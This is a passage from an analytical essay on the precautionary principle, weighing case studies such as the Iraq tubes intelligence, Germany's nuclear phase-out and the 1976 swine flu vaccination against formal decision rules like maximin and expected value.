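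The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA replied that Iraq had specified them too precisely, and was paying too much, for them to be rocket parts. The US Army's specialists in conventional weapons agreed that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

An October 2002 intelligence estimate gave the agencies' collective judgment. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), about ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority. This kind of vote counts opinions without accounting for how much each agency knows. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for American centrifuge development, had no more say about centrifuges than the National Security Agency, which specializes in intercepting communications.

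Everyone agreed that Iraq could have adapted the tubes for centrifuges, and the CIA relied heavily on that agreement when it briefed senior officials. The agency dismissed Iraq's own explanation as a likely "cover story". The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved", because they took even contrary evidence as support for it.

The analysts' suspicion was understandable. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a far larger programme than they had suspected, and in 2002 they feared underestimating Iraq again. According to the WMD Commission, analysts came to demand evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. The strong form of the precautionary principle sets the same burden of proof, and Iraq could hardly meet it while the analysts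 treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

On CNN on 8 September 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, argued for acting early. She granted that there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Iraq could get a bomb, but said "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". She also said the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. According to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation, she already knew that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but did not learn of the rocket explanation until soon afterwards. National Journal (2006) reported that Bush received a one-page summary in early October that included the dissent.

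Rice was right that certainty might come too late, but she left out the harm that a war would do and what could be learned by waiting. According to the October estimate, Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before 2007 to 2009, unless it obtained weapons-grade material abroad, in which case it might need only a year. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003 their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, could report that there was no evidence the tubes were for anything but rockets. Supporters of the invasion answered that Iraq had deceived inspectors before and had let them back in only because American troops were gathering nearby, and that the troops could not stay there indefinitely. That was a reason to limit the wait, but the inspectors had been back for less than four months.

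After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists. It found that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, and that the tubes were best explained as rocket parts. The CIA had rightly noticed that it was odd for Iraq to accept lower-quality tubes made at home while still trying to import very precise ones. The Survey Group put this down largely to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers under pressure to make the rockets more accurate had tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong, and the lead production engineer feared being blamed for rejected parts.

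The WMD Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but officials played down the dissent in public, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. By the end of 2011, about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died in the war and the violence that followed. The invasion was partly a precaution against an Iraqi nuclear weapon, and that threat was a false alarm. Because the invasion also had other aims, not all of these deaths count as harm from the precaution.

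### The strikes on Iran

The evidence about Iran in 2025 was much stronger, because inspectors had measured its uranium. The IAEA reported at the end of May that Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade and far beyond what its civilian reactors needed. That would have been enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors.

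American intelligence agencies had nevertheless judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. Israel said it had newer intelligence of secret weapons work, and attacked on 13 June. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, said that week that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. As with the tubes, people agreed more about Iran's capabilities than about its intentions.

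The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also caused inspectors to lose access to those sites. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the IAEA still could not verify where the highly enriched uranium was. Outsiders therefore knew less about the most dangerous material than they had before the first attack.

An attack can also make its target try harder to build a bomb. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq gave more money and staff to a secret programme, the one that surprised American analysts ten years later. The raid also deprived Iraq of a reactor that might have produced plutonium, so historians still disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

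### Closing Germany's nuclear plants

Many people fear nuclear power, as they fear nuclear war, because a rare accident could be catastrophic. When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Germany had 17 reactors. It shut eight within months and decided to close the rest by 2022.

To measure the effect of Germany's nuclear closures, researchers need to know how the country would have produced electricity without them. Comparing the years before and after would mislead, because wind and solar power were growing fast and the price of coal was falling. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants and used it to predict what each plant would have produced from 2011 to 2017 with and without the closures, given the same demand, weather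 and fuel prices.

In an average year, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity, more than a third of what the reactors would have produced. Plants burning hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, extra net imports 10 and gas plants 8. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the added smoke killed about 1,100 people a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million, or $8.7 billion a year in total. Climate damage and more expensive fuel raised the annual cost to about $12 billion, against $0.2 billion in savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste.

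As with fallout, nobody counted these deaths individually. But the evidence on air pollution is better than that on very small radiation doses. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of Europeans exposed to ordinary concentrations of pollution, so the estimate does not depend on extrapolating far below the levels studied.

The amount of harm is still uncertain. The main estimate relied on figures for damage per power plant from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign against coal power. Jarvis and colleagues also used air pollution monitors near the plants to make a separate estimate of $4.3 billion a year, equivalent to about 540 deaths. They described the two results as consistent, although the main estimate is twice as large. The monitor-based estimate is probably too low because it counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and smoke travels further than that.

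The version that Jarvis and colleagues later published in the Journal of the European Economic Association lowered the estimated total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Other estimates of deaths vary widely, partly because they cover different periods. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, puts avoidable deaths at 5,800, and the campaign group WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) puts them at 24,000.

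One of the two main objections from defenders of the phase-out is that coal plants would have generated a lot of electricity anyway, because coal and carbon permits both became cheap in 2011. RenewEconomy's *The myth of the dark side of Germany’s Energiewende* makes this case. Cheap coal does help explain why the plants ran so much, but the model used the same fuel prices in both scenarios. If the reactors had stayed open, their electricity would still have displaced other generation, which in the model was mostly coal.

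The other objection, made in Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019), is that Germany would not have built wind and solar power so quickly if it had kept its reactors. Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of this. After deciding to close the reactors, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. Crediting the closures with all of that extra power lowered their cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year.

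Renewables may have made more difference later. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries. Germany's carbon emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the mix's after the closures began, but the gap had disappeared by 2023. This suggests that the damage was temporary, but it does not show that the closures eventually became harmless, because Germany would have burned less coal with both its reactors and its new wind farms than with either alone.

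Jarvis and colleagues assumed that without the closures the reactors would have run ten years longer, until 2032. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the closures cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate the paper cites for the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion, so the risk of an accident that costly would have justified the closures only if its probability over those 21 years was at least one in three.

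The actual chance was probably much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has an even chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If its reactors were about as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was at most 0.4 to 1 percent.

The later estimate of €3 billion a year lowers the break-even probability to about 10 percent. An accident in a crowded part of Germany might cost ten times as much as Fukushima, which would lower the probability further, to about 1 percent. The closures therefore pass the test only if nearly every uncertain number is set in their favour. Even then, the government could have prevented more deaths by closing coal plants first.

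### Japan after Fukushima

Japan took all its reactors offline after the Fukushima accident, and most stayed closed for years. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied one consequence of the closures in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38 percent in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Households used less electricity, and some people who cut back on heating died in very cold weather.

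Neidell and colleagues used the regional differences in electricity prices to estimate how much households cut their consumption, then examined whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

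Some of those deaths may have had other causes. The government was urging people to save electricity, and some people would have turned down their heating even at the old price. Imported fuel was expensive in those years, and the yen weakened from late 2012, so utilities would probably have raised prices somewhat anyway. But the estimate also leaves out deaths from the smoke from the extra fossil fuels burned.

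Neidell and colleagues also concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. This comparison does not show whether the shutdown was justified, because the accident had already happened. The deaths from cold should be weighed against those from future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented. Japan had just learned that its safety rules underestimated tsunamis, so it had good reason to think other reactors were at risk too. That supports closing them for inspection and repairs, but keeping every reactor closed for a long time needs a stronger justification.

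The evacuation around Fukushima was another precaution that killed people. Dozens of hospital and nursing home patients died during or soon after hurried transfers. The prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the aftermath of the disaster, including the stress of evacuation and years in temporary housing. Some evacuation was justified, since nobody knew in the first days how much radioactive material would escape. But the danger from radiation was mainly a small increase in cancer risk many years later, while moving a frail patient without medical care could be fatal within hours.

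### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg later reviewed the episode at the government's request, and interviewed the scientists involved for *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Members of the main advisory committee had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 percent, but nobody had asked them for a number at the time. Ford had to choose between protecting the population and doing nothing, and his advisers supported protecting it.

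The programme combined two decisions that officials could have made separately. They had to order the vaccine in spring to have it by autumn, but they could have waited until autumn to decide whether to use it. Albert Sabin, who had developed an oral polio vaccine, came to favour storing it until the virus reappeared. Officials answered that influenza could spread across the country faster than they could vaccinate people. The objection was serious because vaccination takes weeks and does not protect people immediately.

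The virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. But by then the president had promised the vaccine on television and Congress had paid for it. That summer, the manufacturers' insurers refused to cover them against lawsuits. Congress made the federal government liable for claims rather than reconsider the program.

Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. In November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Later studies found about one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases, and about one patient in twenty died. Hansen and Tickner note that the campaign also diverted resources from other health risks.

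Vaccination may still have been a reasonable gamble in March. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them. With about 20 deaths from the side effect, the break-even probability of a pandemic is 0.04 percent, far below the advisers' lowest guess. The advisers did not know about the side effect, but knowing would not have changed the result. By autumn, months without a single new outbreak had made a pandemic much less likely, and the calculation should have been redone then.

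### How often precaution is mistaken

People remember and study these cases because they went wrong, so the cases cannot show how common such mistakes are. The two best-known attempts at a more systematic count are based on cases chosen in very different ways.

Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms among 88 alleged ones. They collected the allegations by searching for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing people in industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. To judge each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and only then for individual studies. They had defined false alarms in an earlier paper with a colleague, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

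The search covered only health and environmental regulation, so it could not have included preventive wars. Closing a nuclear plant would not easily count as a false alarm under the study's definition either, because the risk of an accident is real even if the closure kills more people than it saves. Setting aside such trades of one risk for another makes sense in a study of whether regulators imagined a danger, but a government also needs to know whether the measure did more harm than good.

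The count could also change as evidence accumulates. Hansen and Tickner classed a possible link between mobile phones and cancer as unsettled because few studies had followed people for more than ten years. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phone use was probably not linked to brain cancer, even after ten years or more. Cases can also move the other way if a disease appears after a long delay. One scare that never led to regulation, a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, was a scientific false alarm, and regulators were right to wait.

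Many people believed that Europe had become more cautious than America, based on a few familiar examples such as hormones in beef and genetically modified crops. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues instead listed nearly 3,000 risks from American and European sources, drew 100 at random, and scored which side had regulated each one earlier or more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

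The study found no significant difference between the two sides on average. There was weak evidence that Europe had become relatively more cautious over the period, but for most risks the balance did not change. The familiar examples had given a false picture because people had picked them for being striking. Using a random sample avoids that problem, but the study measured only how strict the rules were, not whether they were mistaken. A good estimate of how often precaution fails would need a similar sample and an assessment of what each measure prevented and what harm it did.

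That assessment is hard because a successful precaution and a needless one can look the same. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might misread the year 2000 as 1900. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while the programmers replied that their corrections had prevented the failures.

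Comparing places that took different precautions can help separate the two explanations. Italy and South Korea spent much less on preparations than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But they also benefited from corrections that international software suppliers had already made, so their experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had acted. A precaution is easier to judge when investigators can look for the danger itself, as laboratories did for swine flu in 1976 and the Iraq Survey Group did for weapons after 2003.

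## Choosing a decision rule: when precaution is justified and when it becomes paralysis

Officials who have estimates of a danger and of the harm a precaution might do still need a rule for deciding whether to take the precaution. The break-even ratio is one such rule, but it requires a probability, and experts may not agree on one. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation, but its best-known critic argues that its strong form gives no guidance at all.

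### The paralysis objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He takes it to require regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Doing nothing violates the principle because the activity continues, but regulating also violates it because regulation nearly always might do harm of its own. The principle therefore forbids every option, including precaution.

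One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the government was deciding whether to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost more than $200 million a year and prevent between 5 and 112 deaths. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close. Their customers had dug private wells, in regions where natural arsenic can reach 700 parts per billion. A strict limit could therefore expose some people to much more arsenic than a loose one.

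Slow, careful testing of new medicines likewise protects patients from bad drugs but deprives other patients of good ones. Sunstein adds that rules that assume a toxic substance has no safe dose would lead to deaths if small doses turned out to be beneficial.

He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and fear dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to overlook a regulation's indirect effects. For example, people can easily picture a reactor accident, but not the deaths from smoke when coal plants replace reactors.

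Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which he calls a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand proof of harm before any regulation. He objects to a version that requires very little evidence and sets no limit on cost, and his objection is weaker against a version that requires more evidence or limits the cost. But any replacement has to work when both acting and not acting carry risks.

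### One decision under several rules

Suppose a government can let a new activity go ahead or delay it until engineers have made it safe. Delay causes a loss of 2 units and removes the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000. One expert puts that risk at 1 percent and another at 0.01 percent.

The expected loss from going ahead is 10 units if the first expert is right and 0.1 if the second is. Delay pays if the risk is above 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2 percent, so the experts' advice conflicts. An official who doesn't know which of them to believe can give the first a weight of w and the second the rest. Delay then pays if:

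w × 1% + (1 − w) × 0.01% > 0.2%

This holds when w is more than about 19 percent. The official can therefore think the first expert is probably wrong and still have good reason to delay. With equal weights, the combined risk is 0.505 percent and the expected loss from going ahead is 5.05 units, against 2 for delay. (The geometric mean of the odds would give only 0.1 percent and favour going ahead.)

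Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is only $19.80. A government that shares this attitude would accept a delay that costs somewhat more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. The worst outcome of going ahead is a loss of 1,000 and the worst outcome of delay is a loss of 2, so the government delays. But it would also delay if the risk were one in a trillion, or if delay meant a loss of 999. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example where one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, people take the first and give up a possible gain of 8 to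 avoid a possible loss of 1.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
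- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The imaginary government meets the first condition, since its experts' estimates differ a hundredfold, and the third if 1,000 units means a ruined country. The second depends on what the government gives up by delaying. Two units might be a slightly higher electricity price or a year without a medicine that saves thousands of lives, and it would be hard to say that the government cared little about losing the medicine. Gardiner thinks most arguments about climate policy are about whether the conditions hold, not whether the rule is right.

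Sunstein reached a similar position in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, where he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which regulators cannot assign probabilities. He argued that regulators should identify the worst cases and choose the measure that eliminates the worst of them, while considering its costs and any new risks it creates. Where regulators can estimate probabilities, he recommended ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

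Some economists prefer minimax regret, under which people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the smallest possible gap between its result and that of the best choice in hindsight. It can conflict with maximin, as the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed with the example of a dying lake. Adding an iron compound might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the lake's death as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Treating the lake could lead to a loss of 17 if the treatment fails, while leaving it alone could lead to a loss of at most 12, so under maximin people leave it alone. Under minimax regret they treat it, because the maximum regret is 5 if they treat it, for harming the animals needlessly, and 7 if they don't, for losing 12 when they could have saved the lake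 at a loss of 5.

A government can also apply maximin to the experts' estimates instead of to the outcomes. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, argues that officials should keep every expert's probability rather than average them. A cautious government can then calculate each option's expected loss under each expert's probability and choose the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. For the imaginary government, the highest expected loss is 10 for going ahead and 2 for delay, so it would delay. This version of maximin responds to probabilities. If the more worried expert had estimated 0.1 percent, the figure for going ahead would be 1, and the government would go ahead.

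### When delay is dangerous too

All these rules favour delay when delay is safe. Suppose instead that delay carries a 0.3 percent chance of the same catastrophe, perhaps because people go on using an older technology that is also dangerous. Both experts accept this figure. The expected loss from delay is now 2 + 3 = 5 units, almost the same as the 5.05 from going ahead.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for delay and the second for going ahead. The lower number wins.

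| Rule | Delay is safe | Delay carries a 0.3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, equal weights | Delay (2 against 5.05) | Delay, barely (5 against 5.05) |
| Maximin, outcomes | Delay (2 against 1,000) | Go ahead (1,002 against 1,000) |
| Minimax regret | Delay (2 against 998) | Go ahead (1,002 against 998) |
| Maximin, experts' expected losses | Delay (2 against 10) | Delay (5 against 10) |
| Strong precautionary principle | Delay | Neither option allowed |

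Maximin now favours going ahead only because a catastrophe after a delay would mean a loss of 1,002 units instead of 1,000. That difference is trivial beside the catastrophe, but it decides the matter because probabilities play no part in maximin. The answer would be the same even if the risk of catastrophe after a delay were one in a billion. Gardiner's conditions prevent this misuse because he requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and neither option does. His rule avoids paralysis because it does not apply here, so the government needs another rule.

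Expected value still gives an answer, but small changes in the estimates can reverse it. Delay is better if the first expert gets more than about 49.5 percent of the weight. If delay's own risk were 0.31 percent instead of 0.3, its expected loss would be 5.1 and going ahead would be better. Nobody knows such risks to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the calculation mainly shows that the government should look for a better option than either.

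The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle as a decision rule. To handle cases where both acting and not acting carry risks, he uses proportionality, which combines consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a measure not also rule it out. Efficiency requires choosing, among the measures that pass that test, the one with the lowest costs and side effects.

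Suppose the principle calls for restricting any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. A country might use it to ban nuclear power. If the country would then burn more coal, the ban could itself cause catastrophic warming through a plausible mechanism, so it fails the consistency test. Requiring stronger containment buildings might pass. The country could also require stronger evidence, so that one of the two dangers no longer qualified, but it would have to apply the same standard to both.

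Consistency is a good answer to Sunstein because it turns his objection into a test that some measures pass. But officials have some freedom in setting the standard of evidence, so someone who wants a ban can look for a standard that the activity's danger just meets and the ban's danger just misses.

The European Commission's 2000 guidelines similarly call for measures that are proportionate, consistent with earlier ones and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Sunstein found the guidelines generally sensible but objected to always giving health priority over economic costs. He argued that a very small gain in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can also damage health.

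### Peterson's proof

Sunstein's complaint is that the strong principle conflicts with itself. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that even quite modest versions conflict with other requirements of rational choice. The more powerful of his two proofs has four premises:

- **Precaution:** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other is better. This does not apply to negligible chances.
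- **Trade-offs:** If ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the risk of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not preferable.
- **Ordering:** A decision-maker can rank all the options, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.

Nobody can consistently accept all four premises. As a simplified example, suppose a country is choosing between two designs for a chemical plant, one safer and the other cheaper to run. If people may trade safety for ordinary benefits, there is some saving at which the two plants are equally good. But if precaution always comes first, the safer plant is better no matter how large the saving. Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle was the premise to give up.

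Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic but disputes the premises. First, the proof requires a list of possible outcomes, so it does not cover cases like the ozone layer, where nobody had thought of the harm. Second, anyone who believes that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe will reject the premise about trade-offs.

His third objection is that Peterson's precaution premise compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can use either of two methods. The first would kill the team in one situation, with a probability of 10 percent. The second would kill them in any of five situations, each with a probability of 4 percent. Under Peterson's premise, the second method is preferable because its most likely fatal outcome has a probability of 4 percent rather than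 10, even though its total probability of killing the team is 20 percent, twice that of the first.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, showed that revising the premises does not remove the conflict. He restricted precaution to options with only one catastrophic outcome each and allowed for outcomes that people cannot compare. He replaced Peterson's trade-off premise with the assumption that, in at least one case, people may choose the option with a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. This assumption contradicts the restricted version of precaution even without the dominance and ordering premises.

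This makes the result more secure and less surprising. A person cannot consistently hold both that a substantially higher risk of catastrophe is never acceptable and that it sometimes is. The proof does not show which belief to abandon, but it requires anyone who defends precaution and wants to allow some trade-offs to say where they are allowed.

Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) examines two ways of doing that and finds a problem with each. One is to ignore small increases in risk. Suppose an official ignores any increase below 1 in 10,000 and is offered three changes to a factory, each of which saves money and raises the risk of catastrophe by half that amount. The official accepts each change in turn, but would have refused all three together because they raise the risk by 1.5 in 10,000. The official's ranking of the factory's designs is therefore circular,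 because each new design is preferred to the one before it but the original is preferred to the last.

The other way is to ignore any risk below a fixed level. An official who ignores risks under 1 in 1,000 could approve ten projects with a risk of 1 in 2,000 each, although together they create a risk of about 1 in 200. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this, the official would have to evaluate every policy at once, which is impossible. In practice, a government could limit the total risk and divide it among projects, though it would then have to decide how much risk to allow each one. Steel told Stefánsson that he takes these results to show which principles of standard decision theory he must reject.

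Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. Officials would first keep only the options that are best under at least one acceptable set of probabilities and values, then use a more cautious rule to choose among them. In the example with a safe delay, each option is best according to one expert, so both survive and maximin selects delay. But if delay meant a loss of 12 units, going ahead would be better even by the worried expert's estimate of a 10-unit loss. Officials would then discard delay at the first step, although maximin alone would still favour it.

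### Ruin and Pascal's wager

The most forceful defence of strong precaution compares humanity to a gambler, who cannot win back losses after losing everything. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may seem reasonable once, but the chance of ruin rises to 63 percent if people take the risk 10,000 times and to more than 99 percent if they take it 50,000 times. The paper also treats the harm as infinite because it would last forever. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

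Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by restricting the precautionary principle to harm that is irreversible and could spread through a whole system. The principle doesn't apply to crossing the road, which can kill a pedestrian but not humanity. They apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to vaccines and small-scale nuclear power because the damage would be limited. (Taleb disclosed that an association of American nuclear operators had paid him for lecturing.) They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

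They are right that small risks add up and that officials who judge each one separately can miss the total. Uncertainty can also be a reason for more caution. If both experts in the example had said 0.01 percent, the expected loss from going ahead would be 0.1 units. If one of them had said 1 percent instead, the expected loss would be about fifty times higher, even if that expert were no more reliable than the other.

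But ruin becomes certain only if the risk from each exposure stays high enough. If the first exposure carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and people learn enough to halve the risk each time, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues also assume that benefits are always finite. A technology that prevented human extinction would have benefits lasting as long as the harm they fear, and banning it might be the ruinous choice. If allowing the technology and banning it both risk infinite losses, their calculation gives no basis for choosing between them.

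Pascal's wager, a much older argument, has the same problem with infinite stakes. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A standard reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In 2002 Neil Manson compared the wager to the claim that the mere possibility of catastrophe, however unlikely, justifies precaution. By that standard, the possibility that the precaution itself will cause a catastrophe counts against taking it. For example, a limit on carbon emissions might lead to a depression, and the depression to a nuclear war.

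Defenders of precaution answer that the danger has to be realistic. Hopster, who defends the principle for climate decisions, says everyone working on the subject seems to agree on this. The bioethicist David Resnik, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges a threat's plausibility by factors such as precedent, analogy and consistency with what scientists already know. By that standard, carbon dioxide warming the planet is a far more plausible threat than an emissions limit leading to nuclear war.

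This reply rules out invented dangers, but it still relies partly on probabilities. Resnik allows that a threat can be plausible even if people think it is almost impossible. If the harm is infinite, such a threat counts as much as a likely one. A government can avoid that result by treating the harm as enormous but finite, and can still spend a great deal on preventing the harm.

### The value of waiting

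In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on infinite losses or a special fear of disaster. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knew how valuable it would be if preserved. Developers who wait can still build later, but once they build, the original landscape can't be restored. If people expect to learn more about the area's value, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, called option value, because they can use what they learn to decide.

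The two experts can show how this works. Suppose a pause does not make the activity any safer, but a study during the pause costs 1 unit and will show which expert is right. Giving up the activity altogether costs 6 units. With equal weights, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 5.05 |
| Give up now | 6 |
| Study, then decide | 1 + (6 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 4.05 |

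If the study supports the first expert, the government gives up the activity and loses 6 units instead of an expected 10. If it supports the second, the government goes ahead, with an expected loss of 0.1 units. The study is worth the one unit it uses because it could change the decision. If it could not help show which expert is right, the government would still prefer going ahead, and that unit would be wasted.

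Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever option is easier to undo, which is not always the precaution. A government can extend or end a pause, but it cannot reverse an invasion and may be unable to reopen a dismantled reactor. Economists make the same point about climate policy, where an early investment in the wrong equipment is hard to recover. Albert Sabin's proposal to store the swine flu vaccine would have kept both options open.

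### Tests for a justified precaution

These arguments suggest several tests for officials:

- Apply the same standard of evidence to the precaution's dangers as to the activity's. This is Steel's consistency requirement, and it answers Sunstein's objection.
- Require a mechanism that fits what scientists know. Without one, Manson's objection applies, and an equally far-fetched story can count against the precaution.
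- Compare each credible estimate of the danger with the break-even probability. If none is above it, the precaution is probably too expensive. This follows from expected value and from the first step of Stewart's proposal.
- Use maximin only if the probabilities are unreliable and the cautious option guarantees an acceptable result at little cost, as Gardiner requires.
- Add up small risks of irreversible, spreading harm instead of approving them one at a time. Taleb and colleagues and Stefánsson both support this, for different reasons.
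- Before pausing, say what people expect to learn and how the answer would change the decision. Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on both.
- Among the measures that pass, choose the one that does the least harm. This is Steel's efficiency requirement.

A precaution doesn't have to pass every test. A proven way to prevent a catastrophe may be worth adopting even if nobody will learn anything from it. But if a measure fails the first test, officials face the problem Sunstein described, in which the rule forbids every option they have.

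Scholars still disagree about whether precaution is a decision rule. Peterson thinks it should guide what officials believe, for instance by making them consider every expert's view, not only the most prominent ones. He defended his proof in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), while Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's attempt to capture precaution in one rule and argues that a few practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better.

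The sharpest practical disagreement is over genetically modified crops. Sunstein counts hunger and vitamin deficiency among the risks of banning them. Taleb and colleagues call the famine argument deceitful and compare it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. They say that hunger comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that people can get vitamins in other ways. The choice of rule therefore depends largely on whether modified crops could cause worldwide, irreversible ruin. If they could not, Taleb and colleagues would not apply their principle, and officials can weigh the costs and benefits as Sunstein recommends.

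## Choosing a measure that can be tightened, relaxed or ended

Officials who have decided that a danger justifies some precaution still have to choose which one. Two measures may prevent the same harm but differ in how much they cost, how easy they are to undo, what triggers them and what would end them. A cheap restriction that lapses when a study is finished needs much less evidence than one that permanently closes an industry. The end condition is the easiest to neglect, because people usually adopt a precaution in a hurry and put off deciding when to end it.

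### Taking a missile off alert

American bombers carried the Short-Range Attack Missile, or SRAM-A, a nuclear missile, to destroy Soviet air defences in their path. Some of these bombers stood on alert, fuelled and loaded so they could take off within minutes. Engineers at the weapons laboratories worried that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another plane crashing into a loaded bomber, might set off the chemical explosive around the warhead's plutonium.

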